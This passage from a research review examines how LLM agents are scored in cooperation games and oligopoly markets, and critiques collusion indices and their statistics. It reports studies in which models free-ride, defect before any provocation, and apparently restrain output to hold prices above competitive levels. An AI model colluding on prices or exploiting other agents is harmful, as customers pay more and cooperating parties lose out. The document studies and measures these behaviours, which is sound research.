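| Public goods | Contribution to own group | 0 | 10 | No |

In the weakest-link game, each agent receives twice the lowest effort that anyone chose, minus its own effort. If everyone else chooses 10, an agent that drops to 9 saves 1 in effort but receives 2 less, so full effort by everyone is an equilibrium. In the common-pool game, whatever the ten agents leave is tripled and shared equally, so leaving a token has the same effect as paying a euro into the street-lighting fund, and taking everything is always best for the individual.

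This difference explains much of the results. Models came within 20% of the Pareto reference 64% of the time in the weakest-link game, but only 2.4% of the time in the public-goods game and 0.5% in the common-pool game. Agents in the weakest-link game give up nothing by choosing full effort if they expect the others to do the same, so the 64% result is better evidence of coordination than of generosity.

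The collective-risk game shows why an evaluator should look at payoffs as well as contributions. Ten agents each receive 10 tokens per round for ten rounds. If they contribute at least 100 tokens in total, they keep the rest. Otherwise, there is a 50% chance that they all lose everything they have saved. Kumar and colleagues give the fair share as about 1.25 tokens per agent per round, but 100 tokens divided among ten agents over ten rounds is 1.0.

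Several small models contributed between 8.7 and 9.8 tokens per round, while larger models contributed between 1.0 and 2.1. The small models contributed so much that their groups would have done better by contributing nothing. An agent in a group that contributes 9 per round keeps only 10 tokens in total, compared with an expected 50 if nobody contributes and 90 if everybody contributes the fair share. On a payoff index with 0 at no contributions and 1 at the fair share, that group scores −1. Distance from the Pareto reference doesn't show whether a group contributed too much or too little.

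Across all the games, a tenfold increase in model size brought play 0.05 to 0.06 closer to the Pareto reference. Asking agents to consider what the others were thinking brought it 0.035 closer. Both effects are small compared with the differences between games.

The sixth game is the common-pool game with fines added. Its main measure is average extraction, which leaves out what the agents spend on fining each other. This measure would have overstated how well Ostrom and colleagues' groups did when they could fine but not talk.

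Kumar and colleagues then had teams of the same models analyse data and write scientific reports on a shared budget. The evidence is mixed for their conclusion that behaviour in the games predicts the quality of this work. Models that put more effort into the weakest-link game wrote slightly more accurate but less complete reports. Models that contributed one standard deviation more in the public-goods game wrote reports that scored 0.05 lower on accuracy and 0.27 lower on completeness, on scales from 0 to 1, but 0.15 higher on quality.

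The analysis includes eleven measurements of each of only 41 models, so individual results like these could easily change with a different selection. These results don't support treating a high contribution score as a general sign of a good teammate.

### Changing the rules to make cooperation pay

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked in *CoopEval* which rules help self-interested agents cooperate. They tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, and told each to maximise its own points. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, the three-player public-goods game with m = 1.5, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers gain by slightly undercutting each other.

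They compared four mechanisms:

- Repetition: the same agents meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
- Reputation: agents meet new partners and see records of their past behaviour.
- Mediation: agents can let a third party choose for them, under a plan that everyone knows in advance.
- Contracts: agents can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

The agents themselves proposed the mediators' plans and the contracts, then voted on them.

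Scores run from 0 when everybody defects to 1 when everybody cooperates. The public-goods columns show the reported payoffs converted to this scale. "After selection" means after a 1,000-step simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

| Mechanism | All four games | Public goods | Public goods after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Reputation, including partners' partners | 0.23 | 0.10 | not tested |
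| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | 0.17 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, although their strongest result for reputation requires sufficiently detailed records. Universal defection also remains an equilibrium. In the repeated public-goods game, an agent gets 1.5 per round while everyone cooperates. If it defects and the others then stop contributing, it gets 2 once and 1 per round after that. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least one half, and it was 80% in this game. The mixed groups averaged 0.33, so they mostly missed an equilibrium that would have given everyone a higher payoff.

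With a mechanism, selection raised the scores because uncooperative models earned less once the others could respond to them. Without one, selection lowered the scores, and the models that sometimes cooperated disappeared. The results with a mechanism are encouraging for designers of systems in which many companies' agents meet. But the simulation only changes the mix of six models whose behaviour stays fixed, so it doesn't test whether a new agent could learn to exploit the rules. Each combination of models also had just three runs. Tewolde and colleagues warn that the same mechanisms could support collusion.

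Contracts make individual scores especially hard to interpret because they move points between agents without changing the total. In the public-goods game with contracts, Claude averaged −0.31 and Qwen3-30B averaged 1.55, both with wide margins of error. Claude was sometimes too generous in the contracts it accepted.

### Do reasoning models free-ride more?

Tewolde and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, one by Li and Shirado and one by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, which found that reasoning models cooperated less than other models. The second study found that reasoning models free-rode in public-goods games. If more capable models cooperate less, cooperation will decline as companies deploy them.

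In the 2026 CoopEval results, however, nearly all the models defected almost every time when there was no mechanism, whether or not they used reasoning. The exception was GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which cooperated about half the time in the other games but still free-rode about 80% of the time in the public-goods game. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.06 in that game both with and without reasoning.

Kumar and colleagues tested several models in versions with and without reasoning. The reasoning versions were 0.02 further from the Pareto reference on average, but the plausible range ran from 0.07 closer to 0.11 further away, which is consistent with either no effect or a moderate one.

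Reasoning itself may therefore matter less than the 2025 studies suggested. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that companies now train all their models on text from reasoning models, which could have spread the same habits to models that don't reason before answering.

Individual scores can hide who is free-riding. In CoopEval's public-goods game without a mechanism, GPT-5.2 scored highest (0.08) and GPT-4o, the most generous model, scored lowest (−0.14). The other models' positive scores came largely from GPT-4o's occasional contributions.

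Free-riding in a single-round game is also the right choice for an agent told to maximise its own points. The repeated game is better for detecting faulty behaviour, because free-riding there can lower the agent's own payoff. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often defected in the first round of the repeated public-goods game, before the other players had given them a reason to.

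## What do the benchmarks assume about the agents?

Calling free-riding the right choice in a one-round game assumes that an agent cares only about its own points. Equilibrium benchmarks usually also assume that agents are neutral about risk, know the rules and the demand curve, know that the others know them too, can work out a best response, and agree on how long play will last. If any of these assumptions is false, agents can appear from their scores to be colluding or incompetent when they are neither.

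### What the agents want

Economists who run laboratory markets try to control what participants want by paying them. According to *Antitrust* (Wellford, 1993), a survey of market experiments for the US Federal Trade Commission, participants must prefer more money to less, earn more when they do better in the market, and earn enough to make the effort worthwhile. A language model isn't paid, so its reason to pursue profit is an instruction in the prompt, which may conflict with habits from training.

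Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had two agents built on Gemini Pro play a repeated Cournot game. An agent that chose quantity *x* earned *x*(15 − *X*), where *X* was the two agents' combined quantity. The agents knew this formula and the number of rounds. In the Nash equilibrium each agent chooses 5, but joint profit is highest when each chooses 3.75. Both agents began at 5, one dropped to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both chose 3.75.

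The agents often appealed to fairness in their written reasoning, so Yao and colleagues modelled each agent as maximising its own profit plus *θ* times the other's, with a penalty for choosing different quantities. If both agents have the same *θ*, each chooses 15/(3 + *θ*) in equilibrium. At *θ* = 0.5, each chooses 4.29, which gives a profit index of 0.82. This would be an equilibrium even in a single round, because each agent cares about the other's profit, but an evaluator could easily mistake it for collusion sustained by threats.

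The evidence that these agents cared about fairness is weak. The researchers estimated *θ* from the same choices it was meant to explain, and a purely selfish pair that expected retaliation could also settle on 3.75. In the final round, when retaliation was no longer possible, an agent switched to its selfish best response. The prompt also mattered, since agents told to maximise only the current round's profit went to the Nash equilibrium. In a related resource-sharing game, the prompt told agents to establish cooperation and punish exploitation. It is unclear from the paper whether the Cournot run used similar wording. If it did, the agents were partly following instructions.

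Even showing agents the payoffs can change their apparent preferences. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to their stories, equilibrium play in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken rose by 7.7 percentage points, and choices that maximised total welfare fell by 10.6 points.

Attitudes to risk can change a benchmark just as much. In a first-price auction with three bidders, each bids two thirds of her value in equilibrium if she cares only about average profit. If her satisfaction grows with the square root of profit, she bids 80%. Such bidders could collude to cut their bids by a sixth and still score as perfectly competitive on the usual two-thirds benchmark.

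Risk attitudes can also differ between groups that otherwise behave alike. Wellford describes an experiment by Gerety in which students and prisoners were about equally willing to rig sealed offers. When Gerety added a random fine, the students focused on its size, while the prisoners focused on the low chance of being caught.

### Sellers who are never told the demand curve

In a common design for testing language models as sellers, the models never see the demand function. Fish and colleagues used this design but compared the models' prices with a Nash price calculated from the full demand function.

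A small example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the two firms from the earlier Cournot market, which have no production costs, face a price of either 9 − *Q* or 15 − *Q*, with equal chances, and neither knows which when it decides how much to make. The average price is 12 − *Q*, so in the Bayes-Nash equilibrium each firm makes 4 units, as before. The table compares their profit with full-information benchmarks.

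| Demand | Nash profit if demand is known | Actual profit | Monopoly profit if demand is known | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (9 − *Q*) | 18 | 8 | 20.25 | −4.44 |
| Strong (15 − *Q*) | 50 | 56 | 56.25 | 0.96 |

The firms made the same choice both times and didn't coordinate, yet they look like an almost perfect cartel when demand is strong and like firms in a ruinous price war when it is weak. Averaging doesn't solve the problem, because their average profit is 32, against 34 for informed Nash players and 38.25 for an informed monopolist, which gives a score of −0.47.

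A fair benchmark calculates both the equilibrium and monopoly profits from the information the sellers have. If they don't know demand, those profits average 32 and 36, as in the earlier market. Equilibrium play then scores 0, and a pair that always makes 7 units in total again scores 0.75.

It is harder to match information in a repeated market because the sellers learn as they go. An evaluator could do it by simulation:

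1. List everything each agent sees, including hints in the prompt.
2. Write a reference seller that receives the same information, estimates demand from past rounds, and chooses what should earn the most this round, given its forecast of the rival's choice.
3. Run two copies against each other many times, and put 0 at their average profit in the rounds to be scored.
4. Give a single owner of both firms the same information, and put 1 at its average profit.

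The learning method in step 2 is itself an assumption, so the evaluator should try more than one method and also report the full-information score. If the scores agree by the final rounds, missing information probably isn't distorting the result.

Fish and colleagues' prompt discouraged prices above a ceiling, which they had set at 2.34 times the monopoly price. This hint is easy to overlook, but it did give the sellers one number derived from the demand formula. Before the main experiment, the researchers tested models in a market with a single seller and chose GPT-4 because it did best. The test is a useful check of whether a model can find a profitable price by trial and error, though the task is easier when no rival is changing prices at the same time.

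*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) included a more direct control. Its sellers chose how much to produce and how much to invest in lowering their costs. With two sellers, the price was 300 divided by total output. The models didn't receive this formula, but they did receive past prices, total output, and their own costs and profits. In the Nash equilibrium, each seller makes 150 units and the price is 1.

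When two GPT-4 sellers met, the average price over the last 50 of 300 periods ranged from 110% to more than 180% of the Nash price across nine runs. (The abstract gives a maximum of 200% *above* Nash, which would be triple the Nash price. The main text says 200% *of* Nash, which is double and fits these averages better.) In the control runs, GPT-4 had the same information but faced a program that always produced the Nash quantity or one that always chose its best response to the previous period. GPT-4 reached Nash play in all three runs against each program, so not knowing the demand function can't alone explain the high prices.

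The control has two weaknesses. The prompt gave each seller a history of having last made about 150 units at a price of 1, so the models started with the Nash answer. A predictable program is also easier to learn against than another model that is still experimenting.

Deshpande and Jacobson offer a further argument that the models held back output on purpose. They calculated that two best-responding sellers would have returned to Nash output from any point in the runs, in about three steps on average. But the simulated sellers could use the demand function, which the models couldn't, so the calculation doesn't rule out that the models failed to learn. All the runs date from March 2025 or earlier and used models that are now old.

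### What agents believe about each other

A seller that knows the demand curve still has to guess its rival's costs. Yao and colleagues didn't tell their agents each other's payoffs, and the agents' reasoning showed that each assumed the other's payoffs were like its own.

Suppose the price is 15 − *Q*, where *Q* is total output, firm A produces for free, and firm B pays 3 per unit. In a one-round equilibrium with full information, A makes 6 units and B makes 3. If each firm wrongly believes the other has the same costs as it does, A makes 5 and B makes 4. Total output is 9 in both cases, so an index based on total output is 0. But total profit falls from 45 to 42 because the high-cost firm makes more of the goods. The monopoly profit is 56.25, so the profit index is −0.27, which makes the firms look more competitive than Nash even though they have only misjudged each other's costs.

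### How long play lasts

Yao and colleagues' agents knew which round was the last, and each round had only one equilibrium. Under those conditions, selfish players who reason backwards from the last round choose the Nash quantity throughout. The static Nash outcome is therefore the right benchmark for selfish, fully rational agents in this game, and the cooperation in the middle rounds departed from it. The agents did react to the ending. One raised its quantity to 4.5 in the ninth round, and an agent chose 5.25 in the final round.

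The same benchmark would be wrong if the agents didn't know when play would end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) corrects this mistake in the paper's first version. The models played a prisoner's dilemma for 15 rounds and cooperated about 90% of the time, right up to the end. The first version compared this with the equilibrium for a known ending, which is to defect in every round, so the cooperation looked like a large departure from equilibrium. But the prompt gave only the current round number, not the total. With this game's payoffs, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, cooperation can be an equilibrium if each player thinks there is at least a 50% chance of another round, so the models might have been playing an equilibrium.

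They also found mismatches in the rules. In a bluffing game, they had derived the equilibrium from payoffs that differed from those the models faced. In the corrected equilibrium, players with low values bluff two thirds of the time, whereas the old target was 0.340. In another game, a message promised both players a point that only one could earn. Evaluators should therefore check the benchmark against the code and prompts, not just the description of the game.

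### Agents that make mistakes

A Nash equilibrium leaves no room for error. Quantal response equilibrium does, and it makes costly errors rarer than cheap ones. In its usual form, the probability that a player chooses action *a* is

P(a) = e^(λU(a)) / Σ e^(λU(a′))

Here U(a) is the expected payoff from action a, given how the others actually play, and the sum covers all available actions. The parameter λ measures how strongly payoffs guide choices. At λ = 0 every action is equally likely, and as λ grows, play approaches a Nash equilibrium. At λ = 1, if an action's expected payoff is 1 lower than the best action's, a player chooses it 37% as often as the best action. If the payoff is 3 lower, the player chooses it 5% as often.

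"Equilibrium" here means that each player responds to the others' error-prone play, and that all the players' choice probabilities are consistent with one another. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from responding noisily to a fixed belief about the opponent. It also tests a model in which a level-1 player responds to an opponent who plays randomly, a level-2 player responds to a level-1 player, and so on.

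Suppose that the two firms facing a price of 12 − *Q* can make only 3 or 4 units each. Making 4 earns a firm 2 more if its rival makes 3, and 1 more if its rival makes 4. If each makes 3 with probability *p*, the average gain from making 4 is 1 + *p*, so

p = 1 / (1 + e^(λ(1 + p)))

At λ = 1, the solution is *p* = 0.23. The table shows what this does to the collusion index.

| λ | Chance that a firm makes 3 units | Average Δ |
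|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

These firms score above 0 without colluding because their only possible mistake is to produce too little, which raises joint profit. If each firm could also make 6 units, some mistakes would lower joint profit.

The benchmark is most useful when λ comes from a source other than the agents being scored. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) takes λ from experiments with people, where estimates range from 4 to 16 on a payoff scale from 0 to 1, and adjusts it for its own payoff units. In the example, a firm's payoffs run from 15 to 20, so the human range for λ becomes 0.8 to 3.2. Sellers that err as often as people do, without coordinating, would then score between 0.05 and 0.36, so such errors alone would not explain a score of 0.75.

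Human errors may be a poor guide to a language model's errors. In *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026), a model guessed which of two boxes a coloured ball had come from. Its estimated λ was close to infinity at a sampling temperature of 0, 13.25 at 0.5 and 8.93 at 1.0. Temperature controls how random a model's output is, and users can change λ by adjusting it, without changing the model.

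Fitting λ to the agents being scored removes much of what the evaluator wanted to measure. Suppose each firm makes 3 units in 40% of rounds and the two choose independently, which gives an average Δ of 0.52. Quantal response equilibrium with λ = 0.29 predicts exactly this behaviour, so the firms score 0 against the fitted benchmark, even if they were holding back output on purpose. In this example, some value of λ gives the same result for any rate of restraint up to 50%. The evaluator could still look for evidence in the timing, such as firms cutting output together or responding to each other's cuts.

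A better approach is to estimate λ with the same model and temperature against a fixed opponent that can't reward restraint, then keep that value when two models play each other. The fit should also predict choices better than a simpler rule does. In their bluffing game, Pechon-Elkins and Chun found that each model's average bluffing rate predicted new choices at least as well as any equilibrium or quantal response equilibrium they tried. They therefore treat λ as a summary of behaviour rather than a measure of the model's rationality.

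### Whose idea of the best outcome?

Defining the social optimum doesn't require assuming that agents are rational, but it does require choosing a welfare function. Cobben and colleagues used three: the total payoff, the worse-off player's payoff and the product of the players' gains. The three agreed in 90% of scenarios and differed only in Chicken, where the total payoff is often the same whether one player swerves or both do, but the other two measures are higher when both swerve.

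GPT-5.1 made up the payoff numbers in these scenarios. To see how much they mattered, Cobben and colleagues drew new ones at random while keeping each player's ranking of the outcomes and, in the prisoner's dilemma, keeping mutual cooperation as the outcome with the highest total payoff. The outcome with the highest total payoff changed in 67% of draws in Chicken and never in the other five games. Models' overall scores fell by 8 points on average, but no model moved more than two places in the ranking of models, so that ranking is more trustworthy than the scores.

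The 90% agreement probably wouldn't carry over to games where the players have different roles. All the scenarios are symmetric in how the players rank outcomes, which makes it easier for the measures to agree. With firms A and B, total profit is highest when A makes 7.5 units and B shuts down. Unless A compensates B, B's profit falls from 9 in the Nash equilibrium to 0. Maximising the lower of the two profits instead gives each firm about 21.7, for a total of 43.4, which is less than the 45 they earn together in equilibrium.

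### A yardstick that doesn't predict

Equilibrium benchmarks are often defended as reference points for measuring behaviour, even if they don't predict it. Wellford points out that experimenters choose the costs and demand in a laboratory market, so they know the competitive, Cournot and monopoly outcomes and can measure how far behaviour is from each. This is much harder in real markets. She repeats the economist Ronald Coase's complaint that judges saw monopoly when prices rose, predatory pricing when they fell and tacit collusion when they stayed the same.

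The defence works well for comparisons within one market. If two groups have the same information and differ only in their prompts, a misplaced zero point shifts both scores. The gap between the scores may be wrong, but the group with the higher profit still gets the higher score, provided that the monopoly profit is above the zero point. The defence also works for measuring harm to customers. In the earlier example, the uninformed firms charged 7 when demand was strong, instead of the informed Nash price of 5, and their customers lost money whatever the reason for the higher price.

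An evaluator who treats the score as evidence of collusion assumes that the same agents would score about 0 if they weren't coordinating. That assumption is false for the uninformed firms, which scored 0.96 without coordinating. Before accusing a group of collusion, an evaluator should test the same agents, with the same information, where coordination is impossible. Deshpande and Jacobson's runs against fixed programs are a good start, though they would be more convincing if the prompt hadn't included the Nash quantity.

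## When does an index between the Nash and cooperative outcomes break down?

Even when the benchmarks match what the agents want and know, an interpolation index can fail because of its arithmetic. The index works well enough in the Cournot market with a price of 12 − *Q* and no production costs, where Nash profit is 32, monopoly profit is 36, and the reference gap is 4. But a small change to the market, or unusual play within it, can produce a score that is meaningless or seems to indicate the opposite of what happened.

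### Dividing by almost nothing

Suppose the two firms' goods are no longer identical. Each firm's price is 12 minus its own output minus *g* times its rival's output. At *g* = 1 this is the original market, and at *g* = 0 the goods are unrelated. Each firm makes 12/(2 + *g*) units in the Nash equilibrium and 6/(1 + *g*) under joint ownership, so the gap in total profit is

72g² / [(1 + g)(2 + g)²]

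The last column of the table assumes that total profit, averaged over many runs, has a standard error of 0.5. The standard error of the index is then 0.5 divided by the gap.

| g | Nash profit | Monopoly profit | Gap | Standard error of Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 36 | 4 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 46.08 | 48 | 1.92 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 65.31 | 65.45 | 0.15 | 3.4 |
| 0 | 72 | 72 | 0 | undefined |

The index divides by zero when the Nash and cooperative outcomes are the same. This happens when firms sell unrelated goods, because each firm is already a monopolist and has nothing to gain from coordinating. It also happens when agents share a single goal and the evaluator uses their best equilibrium as the Nash reference, because that equilibrium is also the best outcome.

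A small gap is more dangerous than a zero gap because the formula still produces a score. At *g* = 0.1, the score's 95% confidence interval extends almost 7 in each direction. The evaluator would need more than 700 times as many runs to match the precision of the original market.

A small mistake can also produce a large negative score when *g* is low. At *g* = 0.1, if each firm makes 6 units instead of the Nash quantity of 5.71, about 5% too many, total profit falls by 0.8% and Δ is −3.4. Overproducing by 5% in the original market gives a Δ of −0.44.

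### When the gap is an estimate

So far the reference profits have been exact. If the evaluator simulates reference sellers to find the Nash profit, as the previous section suggested for agents that don't know the demand curve, the gap has sampling error too. (Systematic errors in the reference are a separate problem.)

The classic way to calculate a confidence interval for a ratio of two noisy quantities is Fieller's method, which Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, explains for researchers outside statistics. It tests every possible score ρ against the data. If the true score is ρ, the observed profit X should lie a fraction ρ of the way from the Nash profit N to the monopoly profit C, so

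X − (1 − ρ)N − ρC

should be zero apart from noise. The confidence region contains every ρ for which this expression is within about two standard errors of zero.

In each row of the next table, X is 35, N is 32 and C is 36, so the estimated score is always 0.75. C is exact, and the errors in X and N are independent. The shortcut is the delta method, which approximates the ratio by a straight line and always gives a finite interval.

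| Standard error of X | Standard error of N | Fieller region | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 to 1.00 | 0.49 to 1.01 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.14 to 1.00 | 0.44 to 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | everything except 1.00 to 1.89 | 0.35 to 1.15 |
| 1.0 | 2.5 | every number | 0.16 to 1.34 |

In the last two rows, the gap of 4 is only 1.6 standard errors from zero. The true gap could be tiny or even negative, so the true score could be arbitrarily large, whether positive or negative. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) suggests that such strange-looking regions may be the main reason researchers avoid the method.

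The shortcut's finite intervals are misleading here. Franz cites proofs that any method that always gives finite limits can miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrary amount. He accepts the shortcut if the denominator's standard error is less than a third of the denominator's value, which is true only in the first row. He also reanalysed a set of published measurements in which the denominator was only just distinguishable from zero. Fieller's method gave an upper limit of 498, while every other method gave one below 10.

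An evaluator can get a finite interval by accepting a lower confidence level. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) proves that finite intervals with guaranteed coverage exist under certain conditions, but only up to a limited confidence level. In the third row, lowering the confidence level of Fieller's method to about 87% gives an interval from −3.07 to 0.94, which is too wide to help much in deciding whether the firms colluded.

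Averaging the ratios from separate runs is also a mistake. If two runs have gains over Nash of 3 and 0.5, and estimated gaps of 4 and 0.1, their scores are 0.75 and 5, which average 2.9. Dividing the average gain by the average gap instead gives 0.85, because the run with the tiny gap has much less influence on the result. In Franz's simulations, confidence intervals built from averaged ratios could become less accurate as the sample grew, because a larger sample narrows the interval without removing the bias.

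### Two outcomes with the same score

In the original market, total profit is *Q*(12 − *Q*), which equals 36 − (*Q* − 6)². The collusion index is therefore

Δ = 1 − (Q − 6)²/4

Each score below 1 can result from two different outputs, one above 6 and one equally far below it. For example, the firms earn 32 and Δ is 0 both at the Nash equilibrium output of 8, where the price is 4, and at an output of 4, where the price is 8. But the customers' surplus is 32 at an output of 8 and only 8 at an output of 4.

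The same is true of the 0.75 that the firms scored at an output of 7. They would also have scored 0.75 at an output of 5, where customers' surplus is 12.5, less than the 18 under a monopoly. Agents that charge more than the monopoly price therefore harm customers more than a perfect cartel would, but get a lower score.

A price index, here (*P* − 4)/(6 − 4), separates the two outcomes that earn 32. It is 0 at the Nash price and 2 at a price of 8. Lee reports a price index for the same reason, and also uses an index of customers' surplus that is 0 at the monopoly price and 1 at the Nash price. A price of 8 scores −0.71 on that index.

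A price index can also mislead when the competitive price is higher than the collusive price. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024) studies competing platforms that each serve buyers and sellers, where the number of users in each group affects the other. It gives an example, which it calls uncommon, where this happens to the price for sellers. Suppose the competitive price is 5 and the collusive price is 4. A platform that charges sellers 6 scores (6 − 5)/(4 − 5) = −1, which looks like fierce competition even though 6 is above both reference prices.

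### Price wars and averages

In the original market, Δ can't rise above 1, but it can fall far below 0. For example, it is −8 at an output of 12. If each unit cost 3 to produce, the Nash profit would be 18 and the monopoly profit 20.25. An output of 12 would then lose 36 and score −24, and each further unit would lower the score.

One price war can therefore outweigh many runs with high prices. Suppose nine runs score 0.75 and a tenth scores −8. The average is −0.13, which indicates slightly more competitive play than Nash. Yet customers are worse off, because their surplus averages 29.25 over the ten runs, compared with 32 in the Nash equilibrium. It takes eleven runs at 0.75 to offset the run at −8 and bring the average above zero.

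The median of those ten runs is 0.75, which describes the typical run much better. Lee reports medians as well as means for this reason. In the market with two Claude and two GPT sellers, three of the 20 runs ended below cost, and the mean was −0.04 while the median was 0.10. But the median of the ten runs would still be 0.75 if four of them were price wars, so an evaluator should also report how many runs fell into each range.

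The index can also exceed 1 if the evaluator sets the cooperative maximum too low. Suppose each firm in the original market must pay 3 to stay open, and the evaluator assumes that a cartel would keep both firms open. The combined Nash profit is then 26 and the assumed maximum is 30. If the agents close one firm, they earn 33 and score 1.75. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* found levels close to 5 after allowing for firms that charge different prices, in an extreme case where buyers and sellers strongly deter each other.

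### When a cartel would close one of the firms

If the first firm still produces at no cost but the second pays 3 per unit, they make 5 and 2 units in the Nash equilibrium and earn 25 and 4. Joint profit is highest when the second firm produces nothing, and the firms then earn 36 and 0. The reference gap is 11 for the first firm, −4 for the second and 7 for the pair.

| Outputs | Price | Profits | First firm's index | Second firm's index | Index of total profit |
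|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 2 (Nash) | 5 | 25 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 and 0 (joint maximum) | 6 | 36 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 and 2 | 7 | 21 and 8 | −0.36 | −1 | 0 |
| 4.33 and 1.67 | 6 | 26 and 5 | 0.09 | −0.25 | 0.29 |

In the third row, the second firm's profit has doubled, but its index has fallen to −1. It would score 1 only if its profit fell to zero. The index of total profit doesn't reflect the price increase from 5 to 7, because total profit is 29, the same as in the Nash equilibrium.

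In the last row, both firms earn more than in the Nash equilibrium, but the average of their scores is −0.08. Eschenbaum and colleagues say their group index equals the average of the two players' scores. An index of total profit always equals that average when both players have the same gap. Otherwise it weights each score by that player's share of the total gap, which here is 11/7 for the first firm and −4/7 for the second, so a fall in the second firm's score raises the index.

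This affects studies of unequal firms. In *The Spoils of Algorithmic Collusion*, Martin, Normann and colleagues (2025) had pairs of Q-learning programs choose quantities in a market where the price was 91 minus total output. They made the firms' unit costs increasingly unequal, from 19 each to 1 and 37, while keeping total Nash output at 48.

| Costs | Nash profit | Monopoly profit | Programs' profit | Δ |
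|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 and 19 | 1,152 | 1,296 | about 1,275 | about 0.85 |
| 1 and 37 | 1,800 | 2,025 | about 1,800 | about 0 |

Collusion, as measured by Δ, disappeared when the firms' costs were very unequal. But the programs together produced even less than a monopolist would, so prices were above the monopoly level. Total profit stayed low because the high-cost firm kept producing. Martin and colleagues conclude that the unequal markets were relatively more collusive than the equal ones.

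They also found that programs with no memory of past rounds ended up very close to the Nash outcome, which suggests that the other programs' restraint depended on reacting to each other. The zero in the table is approximate. The paper describes both firms' profits as significantly above Nash at every level of inequality, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 1,800.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, one of the bargaining theories that Martin and colleagues compare with their results, suggests a way to fix the index. It measures each firm's gain against the most that firm could earn as the only seller. In the market with costs of 0 and 3, those maximums are 36 and 20.25. The second firm's doubled profit then scores (8 − 4)/(20.25 − 4) ≈ 0.25, which is at least positive.

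The drawback of this scale is that the two firms can't both be the only seller. In the original market with equal costs, a perfect cartel that shares its profit equally earns 18 per firm, so each firm scores only (18 − 16)/(36 − 16) = 0.10. The scale is useful for showing which firms gained, but a low score doesn't mean there was little collusion.

### Who gains within the group

Even when all the gaps are positive and equal, an average can be the same for very different divisions of the gains. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* gives three pairs of individual scores that all average 0.1: (0.1, 0.1), (0, 0.2) and (−0.1, 0.3). In the first pair both firms gain a little, while in the last one firm gains and the other earns less than in the Nash equilibrium.

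The paper combines the scores with a generalised mean:

[(Δ₁^γ + … + Δₙ^γ)/n]^(1/γ)

At γ = 1 this is the ordinary average. As γ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. The paper uses γ = 0.5, which means taking the square root of each score, averaging the roots and squaring the result. A negative score has no real square root, so the paper takes the root of its absolute value and puts the minus sign back. For the third pair, the roots are −0.316 and 0.548. Their average is 0.116, which gives 0.013 when squared.

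| Individual scores | Ordinary mean | Generalised mean, γ = 0.5 | Geometric mean, negatives set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0 and 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| −0.1 and 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0 |

Clamping negative scores to zero makes the last two pairs look the same under the geometric mean, because a firm that earns exactly its Nash profit then gets the same score as one losing money in a price war. Both pairs also score as fully competitive, even though one firm in each earns more than its Nash profit.

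Clamping causes the opposite problem with an ordinary mean by raising it. The third pair's average rises from 0.10 to 0.15. Two competitive firms whose scores alternate between −0.4 and 0.4 would average 0.2 after clamping, so noise alone would look like mild collusion.

The generalised mean with γ = 0.5 avoids both problems, but the formula as written squares the average of the roots, which removes any minus sign. The scores (0.1, −0.3) therefore give the same 0.01 as (−0.1, 0.3), although the first pair's ordinary mean is −0.1. An evaluator can fix this by restoring the minus sign after squaring.

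The remedy is also fairly weak when individual scores are well above zero. In Tewolde and colleagues' test of contracts, the average over all four games was 0.80, but individual models averaged from 0.45 (GPT-4o) to 1.14 (Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning). The generalised mean of the six models' scores is 0.78. A reader would learn much more from the lowest and highest scores.

Unequal gains should lower the score if the evaluator wants to know whether every firm is taking part in the collusion. But a measure of harm to customers shouldn't depend on how the firms split the profit, because customers who pay a high price are harmed just as much when one firm keeps most of it.

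### Choosing a repair

The table applies four measures to the examples above. The worst-to-best score assumes that the price can't fall below zero and that no firm can make more than 12 units.

| Example | Δ | Gain and gap | Price index | Worst-to-best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of 7 | 0.75 | 3 and 4 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Output of 8 (Nash) | 0 | 0 and 4 | 0 | 0.89 |
| Output of 4 | 0 | 0 and 4 | 2 | 0.89 |
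| Output of 12 | −8 | −32 and 4 | −2 | 0 |
| Nearly unrelated goods, 6 units each | −3.4 | −0.51 and 0.15 | −1.1 | 0.99 |
| Costs of 0 and 3, outputs of 3 and 2 | 0 | 0 and 7 | 2 | 0.90 |

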